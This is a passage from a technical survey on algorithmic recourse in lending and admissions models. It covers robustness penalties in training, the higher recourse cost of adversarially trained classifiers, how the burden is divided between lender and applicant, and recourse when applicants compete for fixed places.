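Some of this distance comes from making the counterfactuals realistic, a goal that has its own weight in the objective. Lowering that weight from 5, the default, to 1 and raising γ from 0.7 to 0.8 gives HELOC counterfactuals that are closer (1.99 against 2.19) and more likely to survive (94.7% against 92.9%), though slightly less typical of the data. An applicant who can choose only γ would not have this option.

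### Training the model so that robustness costs less

All these controls leave the model as it is and move the applicant. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* proposes changing the model as well. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss at each training record x, with two parts:

μ₁ · (largest gap, within a distance ε of x, between the model's output and a straight-line extrapolation from x) + μ₂ · (size of the slope on features that people cannot change).

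The first part pushes the model to behave linearly around real people, and the second discourages it from relying on features such as age. Both follow from an upper bound on the extra cost of robustness in linear models.

Suppose our applicant can change only her savings, but both features can slip, by a combined Euclidean distance of up to 0.5. With weights (3, 4) on income and savings, robustness adds 0.625 to her cost. If the lender's training reduces the weight on income from 3 to 1 and leaves the weight on savings at 4, robustness adds 0.515. Reducing the weight on income further can't bring the extra cost below 0.5, because her savings alone can slip by that much.

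Training for linearity can reduce the extra cost of robustness in two ways, and only one helps the applicant. Take again the network that approves incomes from £30,000 to £34,000 and from £50,000 up. Someone earning £10,000 needs a £20,000 raise to be approved, but a £45,000 raise to stay approved if her income then slips by up to £5,000, so robustness costs her an extra £25,000. If training fills the gap between the two approved ranges, the robust raise falls to £25,000. If it removes the narrow range instead, the ordinary raise increases to £40,000 and the robust one stays at £45,000. The extra cost drops to £5,000 in both cases, but in the second nobody is better off.

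Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained models on their five datasets, using five train-test splits for each, and then looked for robust recourse against slips of 0.1 standard deviations. They compared their penalty with three alternatives:

- Ordinary training, which is the case where μ₁ and μ₂ are both zero.
- Training on changeable features only, which corresponds to an unlimited μ₂. This also made robust advice easier to find, but it often predicted poorly.
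- An earlier method by Ross and colleagues, which makes the model very responsive to changeable features. It gave low-cost advice, but robust advice was generally harder to find, since a model that responds sharply to improvements also responds sharply to slips.

With the penalty, the share of people for whom the search found robust advice rose by up to 100%, and the cost was generally similar to or lower than under ordinary training. Accuracy did not fall on three of the five datasets and fell by up to 3% on the others. The cost comparison may understate the benefit, because the average includes only people for whom there is advice, and the penalty probably adds people who are harder to help. For neural networks, however, part of the gain may come from the search finding advice that already existed but that it used to miss, because finding the worst slip is a non-concave problem for an ordinary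 network and an easy one for a nearly linear model.

### Adversarial training has the opposite effect

Adversarial training, a different way of making a model robust, raises the cost of recourse. Here the model is trained against the most damaging change of up to ε in each training record. *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations* (Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2024) compares recourse for models trained this way with recourse for ordinary models. It tests logistic regression and neural networks on German credit, census income and COMPAS data, with values of ε up to 0.3.

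The cost was higher for the adversarially trained models, and the difference generally grew with ε. Making the networks deeper or wider did not change it much. The share of people for whom the search reached an approved profile fell as ε grew, and averaged zero for ε above 0.2.

Adversarial training raises the cost of counterfactuals almost by definition. A small change that reverses a refusal is a counterfactual to the applicant and an attack to someone defending the model. If training keeps an applicant's refusal stable against every change of up to ε, her nearest counterfactual must be more than ε away.

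The theorems in the paper are weaker evidence than the experiments. For Wachter's search on a linear model, Krishna and colleagues derive an upper bound on the cost under the ordinary model minus the cost under the robust one. This bound doesn't show that the robust model costs more, because if it does, the difference is negative and any positive bound holds. The derivation also starts from a formula in which the cost falls to zero as λ, the weight on distance, falls to zero, although a search that ignores distance has to go all the way to its target. For a method that searches in the compressed space of a generative model, the bound is proportional to the sum of the two search radii. It therefore resembles the sum of the two costs, which the difference between them can never exceed.

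Both sets of findings can be true, because the two kinds of training constrain the model differently. The penalty of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues lets the model respond strongly to savings as long as the response is smooth. Adversarial training makes the model resist every small change that would flip a decision, whether to savings or age, including the improvements that recourse depends on. The experiments also measure different things. Krishna and colleagues study ordinary advice and measure validity as the share of people for whom a limited search finds advice that works on the model being searched. They do not test whether the advice withstands slips or retraining. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also count how many people can get advice that withstands slips, and a model can do well on that count even if its ordinary advice requires large changes.

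The cost of ordinary advice rose under adversarial training but generally did not under the linearity penalty. Neither paper uses both types of training on the same data, so it is unknown how much of the difference comes from the type of training and how much from its strength.

### Dividing the cost between lender and applicant

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues present their penalty as a way for the lender to share the burden of robustness, which otherwise falls entirely on the applicant. The lender takes on part of it by accepting a slightly less accurate model.

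Lower accuracy harms applicants as well as the lender. If the 3% accuracy loss is in percentage points, it means 300 more wrong decisions in every 10,000. Some of these are loans that end in default, which lose the lender money, and others are refusals of applicants who would have repaid.

A lender could also split the safety margin with applicants. Suppose the lender in the loan example advises a margin of 1.25, half of what is needed to cover slips of 0.5, and promises to approve anyone who follows the advice and ends up with a logit of at least −1.25. The cost falls from 2.5 to 2.25, and the worst slip still leads to approval, but the lender has to approve some people with a class score as low as 0.22. This is a milder version of the unconditional promise that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reject, and it has the same drawback on a smaller scale.

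### When applicants compete for places

So far, one person's success has not affected anyone else's, but many lenders and universities have a fixed number of loans or places. Suppose 100 people apply for 40 loans, and the lender advises the 60 it refuses to reach the score of the weakest successful applicant. If all 60 do exactly that, the original 40 still score at least as high, so for their effort the 60 at best tie for the last loan. The acceptance threshold has moved because everyone followed the advice, even though the model has not changed and nobody fell short of the advised score.

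A safety margin helps an individual here, but if everyone adds the same margin, the threshold rises again. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, therefore chooses the advice for all refused applicants together. A policy decides which of them should act at all and what score each should aim for. It minimises

average cost − λ · (share of refused applicants who are accepted afterwards),

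where both averages include the people who receive no advice, and the cost includes effort that ends in another refusal. Nobody receives advice that costs more than a fixed budget. The algorithm repeatedly works out each person's cheapest way to reach the target, recomputes the threshold that fills the available places, and adjusts the targets. It takes into account how the threshold will respond to the adjustment.

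The experiments used four real datasets and two synthetic ones. Advice aimed at the original threshold had a cost but barely improved applicants' chances compared with no advice. A single higher target for everyone generally gave the best trade-off for low or moderate acceptance rates. Personal targets reached the highest rates, but at a higher cost. On Californian income data with 40% of applicants admitted, raising the budget from 0.25 to 1.5 under personal targets increased the acceptance rate of refused applicants from 9.6% to 51.4% and the average L2 cost from 0.05 to 1.11. At the larger budget, a single target achieved about the same rate at a cost of 0.61.

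The cost figures leave out the people who lose their places. With 40 places per 100 applicants, accepting 51.4% of the 60 who were first refused takes about 31 places, so about 31 of the 40 who were first accepted are then refused. Jabbari notes that initially accepted people may lose out, but the objective gives them no weight. When the number of places is fixed, advice can change who gets in and how much effort applicants make, but not how many succeed.

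The cost also depends on who receives advice. On one synthetic dataset, a policy that could leave people out had an average cost of 0.148, of which 0.050 went on failed attempts. Giving the same targets to everyone who could reach them raised the cost to 0.223, of which 0.121 went on failed attempts, and raised the acceptance rate only from 13.9% to 14.4%. But leaving people out can affect groups unequally. On census income data, the policy advised 84% of eligible men and 67% of eligible women, and acceptance rates rose by 23 percentage points for men and 11 for women.

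When fewer people follow the advice, it becomes more reliable for those who do. On German credit data, when half of the advised applicants acted, total effort halved, but the acceptance rate dropped only from 31.2% to 20.9%.

Repeated rounds make the problem harder. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) simulated applicants who can fail to make a change, delay reapplying or give up. When the advice aimed at the latest threshold, only about 40% of those who carried it out and reapplied were accepted. A fixed safety margin raised that share, but fewer people managed to carry out the advice. A learned policy that adjusts the target to the applicant pool did better on both measures, especially at high reliability. Even with this policy, keeping the advice reliable for five rounds instead of one required harder changes, and this trade-off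 was largest where changes were already hard to make.

With several lenders, part of the extra cost comes from how places are divided among them. Suppose two lenders have one place each. Anna needs a change of 1 for the first lender and 3 for the second, while Ben needs 1 and 1.5. Each would choose the first lender, for a total cost of 2, but it can take only one of them. The total is lowest if Ben goes to the second, at 2.5. Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi (2025), in *Your Recourse, My Loss?*, call this kind of loss the welfare gap, and measure it after converting each cost c into a benefit of e^(−γc), where γ sets how strongly cost differences count. In the example, moving the second lender's place to the first closes the gap without changing the models or the advice. If there are at least as many places as applicants, the gap can always be closed by redistributing them. If there are fewer,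 some applicants go without, and a gap remains however the places are divided.
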